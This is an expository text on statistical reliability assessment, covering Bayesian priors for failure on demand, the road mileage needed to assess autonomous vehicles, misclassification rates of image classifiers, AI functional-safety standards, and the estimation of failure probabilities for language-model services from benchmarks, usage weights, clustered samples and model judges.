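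Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor would be too optimistic if she took her distribution for an old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and used it unchanged as the prior for a new system, even if she were certain that the new system was no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected pfd is about 0.001. After the new system handles 10,000 demands without a failure, reusing the old distribution gives an expected pfd of about 0.00008, but the worst case is 0.00014.

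This is surprising, since a better system should deserve at least as much trust. It happens because the old distribution includes some very high pfds, which a long clean run would rule out. The new version may have improved only in those cases, turning a very bad system into a moderately bad one. A moderately bad system is more likely to pass the tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that the system is good.

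### Carrying miles over to a new version

Zhao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to road vehicles. They imagine an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car's death rate is at least 100 times lower than the human rate. She needs only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If she starts at 10% confidence, she needs 476 million.

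Her 90% belief needs support, such as a thorough analysis of the separate safety system. It is a strong belief to hold about a car, because other drivers can hit it. Waymo's cars had about one-nineteenth as many serious crashes as the benchmark and between a sixth and a fifth as many injury crashes, including crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million by the usual formula, and from 69 million to about 1.6 billion by Zhao and colleagues' formula. They assume that the car's death rate could be as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles, and the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% probability at that rate. A car that safe would almost never be involved in a death, so a single death makes a higher rate far more likely. An assessor who could justify a less extreme lower limit would need fewer miles.

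For an update, they also take into account the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table shows how many miles without a death the new version must drive to support the same claim, assuming the old version has driven 69 million miles without one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Miles the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
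| 80% | 170 million |

Pooling all the miles, as if nothing had changed, is correct only in the first row. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the requirement, or nearly five weeks of driving at Waymo's pace. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor began with a 90% belief in the old version and has only a weaker, indirect reason to trust the new one. If the engineers can analyse the new version's safety system as thoroughly as they did the old one's, she can start again with the same 90% and ask for 69 million miles.

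Beyond a certain point, more miles without a death on the old version increase the number of miles the new version needs. If the assessor is 80% confident that the update did not make the car more dangerous, the new version needs about 162 million miles when the old one has driven 500 million without a death, and about 258 million when the old one has driven 10 billion. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. The best explanation for such a long clean record is that the old version was almost perfect, and the better it was, the easier it is for the new one to be worse. Under the least favourable prior, the old miles then strengthen the possibility that the update made the car more dangerous, and only miles driven by the new version can rule that out.

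## Image classifiers with fixed weights and varied inputs

A driverless car's crash rate depends on all its parts and on other drivers, so engineers who build the part that recognises traffic lights need a failure rate for that part alone. This part is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each image one of a fixed set of labels, such as "red" or "green". The label depends on the network's weights, often millions of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the network labels most of a large set of example images correctly. After training, the weights are fixed, so the same image should always get the same label.

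### What a fault is in a trained network

A network with fixed weights can occasionally give the same input different labels on different runs. Most networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. The processor rounds each partial sum, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* that these differences can change an input's label, sometimes only once in a thousand identical runs. The label changed only for inputs very close to the boundary between two labels. They tested a simple linear classifier and networks for graph data, not images. An assessor can treat the order of addition as part of the demand, like any other state of the computer.

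A wrong label is therefore a systematic failure, but it is hard to say what the fault is. Suppose a classifier labels red lights "green" when the sun is low behind them. Somebody could look for the faulty line in an ordinary program, but a network's mistake comes from weights that also produce the right labels for other images, and nobody can point to one weight as the error.

There is also no full specification to compare the network with. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a specification, so developers cannot trace a particular behaviour to a written requirement. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text.) Retraining with more low-sun images may fix the problem with red lights, but it can also change how the network labels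 other images. Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound assumes that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that assumption is hard to defend for a network.

The failure region is still well defined as the set of all images that get the wrong label. An attacker can make many networks mislabel an image they had labelled correctly by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The failure region may therefore include many tiny pockets among the correctly labelled images, and a correct label for one image does not guarantee a correct label for another that looks the same.

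### The probability of misclassification per input

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, measure a classifier's reliability by its probability of misclassification per input (pmi):

pmi = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability density of image x in actual use, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 otherwise. This is the formula for the ticket machine with an integral in place of the sum. The pmi is the classifier's probability of failure on demand (pfd), where each demand is one image and the oracle is the correct label.

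Machine-learning theorists call the same quantity the generalisation error. In *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) define it as the probability that a model gives the wrong label to a random input from the underlying distribution. They distinguish it from the empirical error, the share of wrong labels in a particular sample.

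Test accuracy is 100% minus the empirical error. If testers draw 10,000 images at random from the operational profile and the classifier gets 100 wrong, the estimated pmi is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the images come from a different distribution, the interval does not apply to the pmi in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers normally collect balanced data, because they want the network to do well on every category, including those that are rare in use.

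The labels also have to be right. If people mislabelled one test image in 200, a perfect classifier would score only 99.5%, and testers could not use those images to check a pmi of 0.0001.

A single pmi also counts all mistakes equally, even though labelling a red light "green" could kill somebody and the reverse mostly causes delay. Zhao and colleagues say their method can estimate each kind of mistake separately.

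### A classifier with 99% accuracy at night

In an invented example, a company tests a traffic-light classifier on 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from daytime driving. It then installs the classifier on a night bus.

| | Day | Night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong labels | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Share of labels wrong | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of the bus's images | 10% | 90% | 100% |
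| **Contribution to the pmi on the bus** | **0.05%** | **4.95%** | **5.0%** |

The 99% accuracy is a fair estimate for a vehicle that does a tenth of its driving at night. On the bus, the same weights give a wrong label five times as often. An assessor who knew only the overall accuracy and the two profiles could have used the k-fold rule for reused software to show that the pmi on the bus is at most 9%.

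The estimate for the bus is also less certain than the original, because it depends mostly on 1,000 images. The 95% upper bound on the share of wrong labels at night is 6.8%. If the testers took all their night images in dry weather on well-lit streets, even that bound may be too low for the bus.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

An accuracy test tries each image once and does not examine the similar images around it. To cover those images, Zhao and colleagues propose dividing the possible inputs into small cells, estimating how often inputs from each cell occur in use and how much of the cell the classifier gets wrong, and combining these estimates. They explain the method with a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a unit square. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

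The cells must be small enough that every point in a cell has the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues estimated the necessary size from the distances between data points with different labels. They got 0.004013 and chose cells with sides of 0.004, which divides the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). The same idea should work for images, since earlier researchers found that images of different things differ by much more than the tiny changes used in adversarial examples.

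They estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use by placing a smooth hump over every data point and adding the humps. They then multiply the height of the sum at the cell's centre by the cell's area to get the cell's probability. This assumes that the data points are a random sample from the operational profile.

They then run the classifier on random points within each cell and count the wrong labels. If a cell contains a data point, that point's label is the oracle. They cautiously count the whole cell as wrong if its data points have different labels. In the many cells that contain no data, the oracle is the label the classifier itself gives most often.

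Finally, if Opᵢ is the probability of cell i and λᵢ is the share of the cell that the classifier gets wrong,

pmi = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ.

A cell that receives one input in 50,000 and is 10% wrong adds 0.000002 to the pmi. Both numbers are estimates, so each has a mean E and a variance V. If they are independent, the variance of a cell's contribution is

E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ].

Summing these over all cells gives the variance of the pmi. The 97.5% upper bound is the estimated pmi plus 1.96 standard deviations.

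Zhao and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify. In the Siemens example, each hump has a standard deviation of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so one data point affects the estimated probabilities of thousands of cells at once.

They applied the method to three sets of points in a square and to two well-known image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object).

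| Data | Test error | Average share wrong, all cells equal | Estimated pmi | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% | none |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none |

In the Siemens example, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. Weighting the cells by use therefore raises the estimate from 0.298% to 0.489%.

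The upper bounds seem too close to the estimates. Zhao and colleagues label the number given with each estimate a variance, but their bounds follow only if these numbers are standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound for the Siemens challenge should be about 0.88%.

A bigger problem is that the estimated pmi for the three sets of points is lower than the test error, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse set. If the test points came from the operational profile, the test error is a fair estimate of the pmi, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the robustness of these classifiers, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its label. But the empty cells could also explain it, because if a classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, its own wrong label becomes the oracle and the method records no failures there. This would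 fit the results, since the gap is widest for the sparse data and narrowest for the dense data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote gives the wrong label in regions where the classifier does worse than chance, which are the regions an assessor most needs to find.

### What breaks with real images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Most would contain only meaningless patterns that no camera would record.

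For the two image sets, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a second network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR10, and divided this much smaller space into cells. They examined only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR10. At the speeds they report, this would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR10. They left out the variances, so there is no upper bound.

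One proposal is to examine enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and count the remaining 1% as failures. This is cautious, but it can add 0.01 to the pmi, ten times the pfd of 0.001 required at Sizewell B.

For images, the estimated pmi is higher than the test error. The method adds random changes to the pixels and treats all changes up to a certain size as equally likely. The 23.4% for CIFAR10 is thus the failure probability under a profile full of artificially disturbed images, which an ordinary camera might rarely produce. Zhao and colleagues list realistic variation within a small region, such as changes in lighting, as an unsolved problem. They also lack an accurate way to estimate an operational profile for images, a reliable oracle for unlabelled images, and an efficient way to find failures that are very rare within a region.

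*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method by examining a random sample of regions and weighting the results by use. This restores an upper bound, but the bound accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the estimated profile.

They also compared ordinary networks with networks trained with adversarial examples. For CIFAR10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated pmi. Which network is more reliable depends on the operational profile, in particular how often disturbed images occur in use. For a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs, adversarial training lowered average precision (a standard accuracy score) from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss may make the robot less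 reliable overall.

Later researchers have applied the approach to language models, beginning with *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) replaces the tiny cells with broad groups of demands, based on features such as the type of task and its difficulty. It also allows for uncertainty about how often each group occurs. Broad groups avoid the rapid growth in the number of cells, but a group's failure probability can change if the mix of demands within it changes.

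### Ten thousand frames from one drive

The rule for failure-free tests requires independent demands, and consecutive video frames are not independent because each is almost the same as the one before. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 10,000 frames in about five and a half minutes. Even if the traffic-light classifier labels all of them correctly, the rule's upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.0003, is not justified.

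Suppose the car passed 20 traffic lights and each one appeared in 500 frames. If the classifier tends to get a light right or wrong for the whole approach, the drive contains about 20 demands, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14%. Even 20 may be too many, because all the lights shared the same weather, camera and city. The recording is closer to a single demand when it is used as evidence about other drives.

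Correlation also affects how much a wrong label matters. Suppose a classifier sees 500 frames of each light and mislabels 1% of all frames. If the mistakes are independent, each light has about five wrong frames, and software that acts on the majority label will almost never get a light wrong. If the classifier instead mislabels every frame of one light in 100, the software will be wrong about 1% of lights. The pmi per frame is 1% in both cases, so an assessor who cares about lights should measure the failure rate per light.

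In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) take this approach with a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They count each decision, rather than each camera sample, as a demand, and restrict the data to one set of conditions, such as dry daytime city driving within a narrow range of speeds. They still describe independence as "only approximate, at best". Their illustrative log contains 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards, and would cover only 83 minutes of driving at ten decisions a second.

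An oracle is hard to provide here too, because if the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. An analyst has to reconstruct it with a simulation.

Salako and Muhammad also show that a log with too little detail can make a classifier look better than it should. They imagine an assessor who is 90% confident before the test that the monitor meets a very strict target. After a long clean run, it makes one mistake. If the log records only "one failure", enough further correct decisions will bring her back to 95% confidence in the bound she had claimed, but no number of them will if the log records a false alarm. This happens because she has set a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each kind of failure. Under the least favourable prior, a monitor that meets the target never gives false alarms, so a single false alarm proves that this one does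 not meet it. She can avoid this by also setting a minimum probability for each kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad use 10⁻¹⁵.

### Standards on AI in safety functions

TR 5469 uses the IEC 61508 definition of systematic failure and extends the usual measures against such failures to cover AI. It notes that AI outputs are often called probabilistic "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". The hardware that runs a network can still have random hardware failures.

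The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify the extra methods needed. In Class III, no known methods would reduce the risk enough. A neural network's software libraries may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III. The class depends on the available methods, not on a measured failure rate. According to the report, better accuracy is not generally enough to ensure the required safety properties.

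The first edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, came out on 8 January 2024, and the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and cannot require anyone to state a failure rate.

Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements. The original proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, covers topics including properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, but its scope sets no numerical target. In May 2024, ISO and IEC registered separate projects for Part 1, on requirements, and Part 2, on guidance. In April 2026, the certification company Nemko still described the specification as forthcoming.

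According to Salako and Muhammad, the road vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that are not good enough for the situation even though no component is faulty. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI and gives guidance on building a safety argument. A network that runs as trained but misreads a sign would come under ISO 21448, although its mistake is a design fault in the sense used for software.

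ISO 26262 gives each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how rigorous the development and checking must be. It does not specify a pmi for classifiers. Salako and Muhammad use an illustrative target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ wrong decisions per decision, and say they did not derive it directly from ASIL D, the strictest level. The number equals a hundredth of the American road death rate per mile in Kalra and Paddock's report, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because a car makes many decisions per mile and most wrong decisions do not cause a death.

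Dong and colleagues describe how to derive a target for a particular system. For a simulated underwater vehicle, they start with an accident, such as coming too close to a pipeline, and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to it. Once someone has set an acceptable probability for the accident, an analyst can work down the tree to find the highest acceptable pmi for the vehicle's classifier. Dong and colleagues suggest basing this probability on the past performance of human divers and remote operators. Historical data on that performance may be lacking, and Dong and colleagues urge the industry to start collecting it.

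## Language model services and failure probability for a given group of users

An image classifier gives the same image the same label almost every time, so each image is either inside its failure region or outside it. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next, even with the same weights.

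### A failure probability for each prompt

Each prompt x has its own failure probability, q(x), which is the share of failures among its answers if somebody sent it a very large number of times. If p(x) is the probability that the next prompt is x, then

pfd = Σ p(x) q(x), summed over all prompts.

For the ticket machine, q was always 0 or 1. An assessor could make q 0 or 1 for a language model too by counting the random numbers that select the tokens as part of the demand. With the same prompt and the same random numbers, the model gives the same answer, apart from the rounding differences on graphics processors.

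The two sources of uncertainty have different consequences when a customer resends a failed prompt. Suppose two services each fail on 1% of prompts in use. The first has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt, while the second always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. A customer who sends one prompt runs the same risk with either. If the prompt fails and she sends it again, she has a 99% chance of success with the first service and none with the second.

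The services also need different tests. If testers send 100 prompts to the first service 100 times each, they will see about 100 failures. With the second, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 prompts is a failing one, in which case all 10,000 answers will be right. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives a Bayesian method for calculating intervals from repeated answers to each question, so testers can sample until the intervals are narrow enough. But repeating a prompt only reduces the uncertainty about that prompt, so testers have to send new prompts to learn about the others.

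Some real results look more like those of the second service. In an experiment in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 257 Python programming tasks. Its first attempt passed the tests on 47.1% of the tasks, and at least one of three attempts passed on 49.4%. If every task had the same 53% chance of failure on each attempt, at least one of the three attempts would have passed on about 85% of the tasks. So most of the tasks that failed once probably failed nearly every time.

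Engineers can remove most of the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. Each q(x) then becomes 0 or 1, but the average over all prompts may go up or down.

### Zhao's argument

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability belongs to a model together with its users and the conditions in which they use it. Littlewood had already proposed treating reliability as a property of software and its environment together. Zhao puts more weight on what the users require, because two groups can send the same prompts and disagree about which answers are failures. For example, a hospital may count a model's refusal to answer a medical question as correct, while a medical student may count it as a failure.

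His main example is an invented customer-support service. A language model reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents, answers questions about bills, and can recommend passing the case to a person, but it cannot change the account. The company will accept the service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in a conversation about a disputed bill is below 2.5%. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, revealing private account details, and claiming to have resolved a dispute that is still open.

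In the example, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. The company should not accept the service on this evidence because the upper bound is above 2.5%, although the true probability may still be below 2.5%. If the share of failures stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,450 conversations in total to bring the bound below 2.5%.

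Zhao lists ten matters that an assessor must settle before modelling reliability. The table applies them to a reactor protection system and the billing service.

| Matter to settle | Reactor protection system | Billing service |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | pfd below 0.001 | Serious failures in under 2.5% of conversations |
| Unit of exposure | One demand for a shutdown | One conversation, often with several turns |
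| Failure | No shutdown when the plant needs one | Bad outcomes of differing severity |
| Oracle | Specification and plant model | Expert reviewers, or a model trained to judge |
| Random process | Fixed outcome for each demand | Sampled answers |
| Dependence | Little, if operators reset the system | Earlier turns, shared documents, repeat customers |
| Operational profile | Frequency of each plant emergency | Changing mix of disputes, languages and customers |
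| Variation within a demand | Small differences in sensor readings | Wording, layout and attachments |
| Statistical uncertainty | Mainly the sample of demands | Also the judge's errors and the estimated profile |
| Lifetime of the claim | Until the software, plant or demands change | Until the model, instructions, documents, filters or users change |

Zhao acknowledges that none of these is unique to language models. A service like this one is difficult because it raises nearly all of them at once.

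Analysts can easily overlook variation within a demand. Customers will phrase "customer asks why the bill went up" in thousands of ways, even if an analyst lists it as one demand. Suppose 80% of them use wordings on which the service fails 1% of the time, and 20% use wordings on which it fails 11% of the time. The failure probability for the demand is 3%, but a tester who tries only a common wording will estimate 1%. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of a prompt moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. That was the largest difference they found, and it does not show how often users send the bad formats. If testers draw whole conversations at random from real use, the sample already includes this variation, and adding it again would count it twice.

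A claim can also become outdated quickly. A company that rents a model may not control when the supplier changes it, and a new version of the policy documents can change the answers even if the model stays the same. The old record then comes from a slightly different system, as it does after one of Waymo's software releases.

### Why a benchmark score is a different quantity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The share of wrong answers is an average of q(x) over those tasks, usually with equal weights. The failure probability in use is an average of q(x) over the users' prompts, weighted by how often users send each prompt. Like a count of faults in Adams's IBM data, a benchmark score leaves out how often each failure would occur in use.

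The weights would be easier to correct if the values of q were the same in the benchmark and the billing service, but often they are not. Researchers usually run a benchmark on the model alone, whereas the service adds instructions, documents and filters. Benchmark questions also tend to be hard, because developers want to find weaknesses and tell good models apart. Zhao compares this to a driving lesson in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the pupil does badly, so the lesson is not a sample of the pupil's ordinary driving.

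Benchmark results can still contribute to an estimate if an assessor can justify the link to real use. She might find that a third of the questions resemble those her customers ask, and reweight the results accordingly. Reweighting can't account for kinds of questions that the benchmark leaves out.

### HIP-LLM

HIP-LLM, the method set out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, includes the users' mix of tasks in the calculation. An assessor divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. If θᵢⱼ is the probability of success on a task from subdomain j of domain i, the overall probability of success is

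s = Σ Wᵢ Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ.

Here Wᵢ is the share of all tasks that belong to domain i, and Ωᵢⱼ is the share of that domain's tasks that belong to subdomain j. HIP-LLM calculates the probability of completing the next N tasks without a failure by averaging sᴺ over the probability distribution of s, as in the earlier prediction for reactor demands.

The method also uses results from one subdomain when estimating success probabilities for others in the same domain. Suppose an assessor has seen only 10 tasks in a subdomain, with 6 successes, and evidence from the rest of the domain suggests a success probability of 0.9. If she gives that evidence the weight of 30 tasks, her estimate is (6 + 0.9 × 30)/(10 + 30), or about 0.83. With 600 successes in 1,000 tasks, the same calculation gives 0.61, because the subdomain's own results have far more weight. HIP-LLM infers both the 0.9 and the 30 from the data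 and a prior.

Sharing of this kind can mislead when related tasks differ. HIP-LLM puts both BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and RACE-H (reading tests for high-school pupils) in the reasoning domain, but GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. An assessor with many BoolQ results and very few from RACE-H would have overestimated GPT-4o's performance on RACE-H.

The "imprecise" part of the name refers to the prior. An assessor chooses a range of priors instead of one and reports the range of conclusions. Suppose a coin lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A prior equivalent to having seen two heads and two tails gives an expected probability of heads of 5/14, or 0.36. If the assessor allows anything from one to three earlier heads and one to three earlier tails, the expected probability lies between 0.29 and 0.43. (The published example gives 0.31 to 0.38, which is too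 narrow for the priors it describes.) The range shrinks as the data accumulate.

The experiments tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two sets of coding tasks and the two reading sets. The effect of the usage weights is clearest in the reading results. The table gives the share of failures, calculated from the published scores.

| Mix of reading tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
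|---|---|---|
| 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 48% BoolQ, 52% RACE-H | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H | 41.2% | 15.4% |

Users who mostly ask yes-or-no questions would notice little difference between the two models, but GPT-4o fails more than two and a half times as often as the other model for users who mostly set reading tests.

Long runs without failure are unlikely for any of the four models. With all four datasets weighted by size, Sonnet 4.5 has a success probability of about 0.81 per task, which gives it a 12% chance of completing ten tasks in a row. For GPT-4o, the figures are 0.68 and 2%. The published discussion gives all four models success probabilities between 0.80 and 0.87 and ranks GPT-4o second, but its own scores and weights place GPT-4o last.

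A comparison of HIP-LLM with other methods is also hard to interpret. The simulated tasks had a known overall success probability of 58.6%. With 1,900 tasks and the correct usage weights, every method came within 1.3 percentage points of that value, so the test hardly separates them. With 19,000 tasks, the published medians for HIP-LLM are about 0.58, but the published 90% interval starts at 0.583. A median cannot lie outside its own interval, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

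### Where the usage weights could come from

The weights in the HIP-LLM experiments came from the sizes of the datasets, which are unrelated to how often people need each kind of task. The HIP-LLM paper acknowledges this and points to published usage data as a better source. OpenAI's 2025 report *How People Use ChatGPT* describes what different groups of users do with it, and a system called Clio collects privacy-preserving statistics on the tasks people bring to AI.

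An analyst could use the published share of each kind of task as a first estimate of the domain weights, then replace it with figures from her own service's logs. This is much like the first steps of Musa's procedure for an operational profile. The published shares are averages over very large populations, so they may be far off for one company's customers. The categories are also broad, so the mix of tasks within each one matters too. "Writing", for example, could include both birthday messages and tenancy agreements.

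Privacy rules may prevent an analyst from reading a service's logs, and rare but serious requests may hardly appear in them. Users also stop asking for things that a service does badly, so the logs of a poor service can contain easier requests than it would receive if it improved.

### 2,000 prompts that count as 417

Test prompts often come in groups, such as several questions about one document or several bills from one customer. If the model misreads the document, it may get all the questions wrong. For n prompts in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of any two prompts in a group, the equivalent number of independent prompts is

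n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 2,000 prompts in 100 groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2 within groups, the effective sample size is 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 417. If 2% of the answers are failures, the 95% interval for the failure probability is about 0.7% to 3.3%. Treating the prompts as independent would give an interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%, which is too narrow.

Answers to the same prompt also form a group. The correlation is then the variance of q(x) across prompts, divided by pfd × (1 − pfd). It is 0 for the service whose prompts all have a failure probability of 0.01, and 1 for the service in which 1% of prompts always fail. For the second service, 100 answers to one prompt count as a single observation.

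Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought this correction into the evaluation of language models. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population and calculates a clustered standard error, which allows for groups of questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, cites Miller for cases in which the clustered error is more than three times the usual one. An error three times as large means that the test contains only a ninth as much information as it appears to. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because some questions are hard for both. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this to more than two models.

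Miller's intervals rely on a normal approximation, which suits error rates of 10% or 40% but is inaccurate for very rare failures. After a test with no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. The 3/n rule for independent tests still gives an upper bound above zero in this case.

HiBayES (Luettgau et al., 2025) handles groups with a Bayesian model of domains and subdomains, a structure that HIP-LLM adopts. HiBayES starts from priors that contain almost no information and gives one distribution instead of a range. Neither Miller nor HiBayES uses explicit usage weights, so both estimate the failure probability for users whose tasks resemble the test set. An analyst who wants a figure for a particular group of users has to reweight the results.

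### A judge that is right 99% of the time

People cannot read millions of answers, so companies often use another language model as the oracle. Suppose 0.1% of a service's answers are failures. The judge flags 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the good answers (its specificity). In 100,000 answers:

| | Answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 90 |
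| Good answers | 99,900 | 999 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,089** |

The judge flags 1.09% of the answers, nearly 11 times the true failure rate, and only 8% of the flagged answers are real failures. The same judge would estimate the failure rate much better for a service that fails on 10% of answers. It would flag 9.9% of them, and 91% of the flagged answers would be real failures.

An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct the result:

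true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, or 0.001, which is the true rate. But the analyst must know the specificity very precisely. If it is really 98.9% and she uses 99%, she will calculate a failure rate of 0.21%, about twice the true value. If it is really 99.1%, she will get a negative number. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 good answers.

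Having people check only the flagged answers takes less work. They would read 1,089 of the 100,000 answers, find the 90 real failures, and divide by the sensitivity of 0.9 to estimate 100 failures in total. They would still need to measure the sensitivity, which takes a collection of known failures like those the service produces.

A second model judge may not help detect bias in the first. Zhao notes that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or answers from their own model, and that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on raw judge scores as common but far too risky. It presents evalstats, a statistics package that includes corrections for judge error.

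### Conversations with memory

HIP-LLM assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. Most chatbots let users start a new chat, but many people continue an old one. The model receives the whole conversation with each new prompt, including its own mistakes. If it misreads a bill in its second answer, it may build on that misreading in later answers. Users also change their prompts in response to what they have just read.

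HIP-LLM tries to check how much this matters. It reports a session in which a model was given 300 BoolQ questions and the stored conversation grew to about 201 kilobytes. It then repeats its calculations with success probabilities of 94.0% and 94.5% on those questions instead of 91.5%. This changes the average but does not make failures cluster, so it does not test the independence assumption.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues addressed clustering in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 tasks from the same four datasets, in one long conversation for each domain. They fitted a hidden Markov model to the results, which assumes that a conversation is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own probability of success, and can move to another state after each task.

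For Claude's reasoning tasks they chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. At the fitted rates of change, a conversation would stay in a state for an average of 16 to 45 tasks, depending on the state. The 95% interval for the probability of success was 22 percentage points wide, much wider than HIP-LLM's. For Claude's coding tasks a single state gave the best predictions, and the two methods' results were similar.

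This is weak evidence that memory causes failures to cluster. On the tasks held back for checking, the three-state model made Claude's results only about 1.2 times as probable as the one-state model did. When Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues shuffled the order of the results, which should remove any clustering in time, the interval stayed just as wide. In a simulation with independent outcomes, the hidden Markov model gave an interval more than five times as wide as HIP-LLM's. Much of the extra width therefore seems to come from the model's greater flexibility. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and caution that conversations built from benchmark questions are not direct evidence about real ones.

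### Replacing the prompt as the unit

A simpler solution is to count a whole conversation as one demand, from when the service clears its memory until the conversation ends. Strigini and Littlewood recommended the same for programs that keep data between runs. Failures can then cluster within a conversation without affecting the statistics. The assessor has to decide in advance what ends a conversation, and whether to count it as a failure if the customer gives up or the service passes her to a person.

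As with video frames and traffic lights, the unit can change the figure a great deal. If a conversation has 20 answers, each with a 1% chance of failure, and the failures are independent, about 18% of conversations contain at least one failure. If the answers in a conversation always fail together, the figure is 1%.

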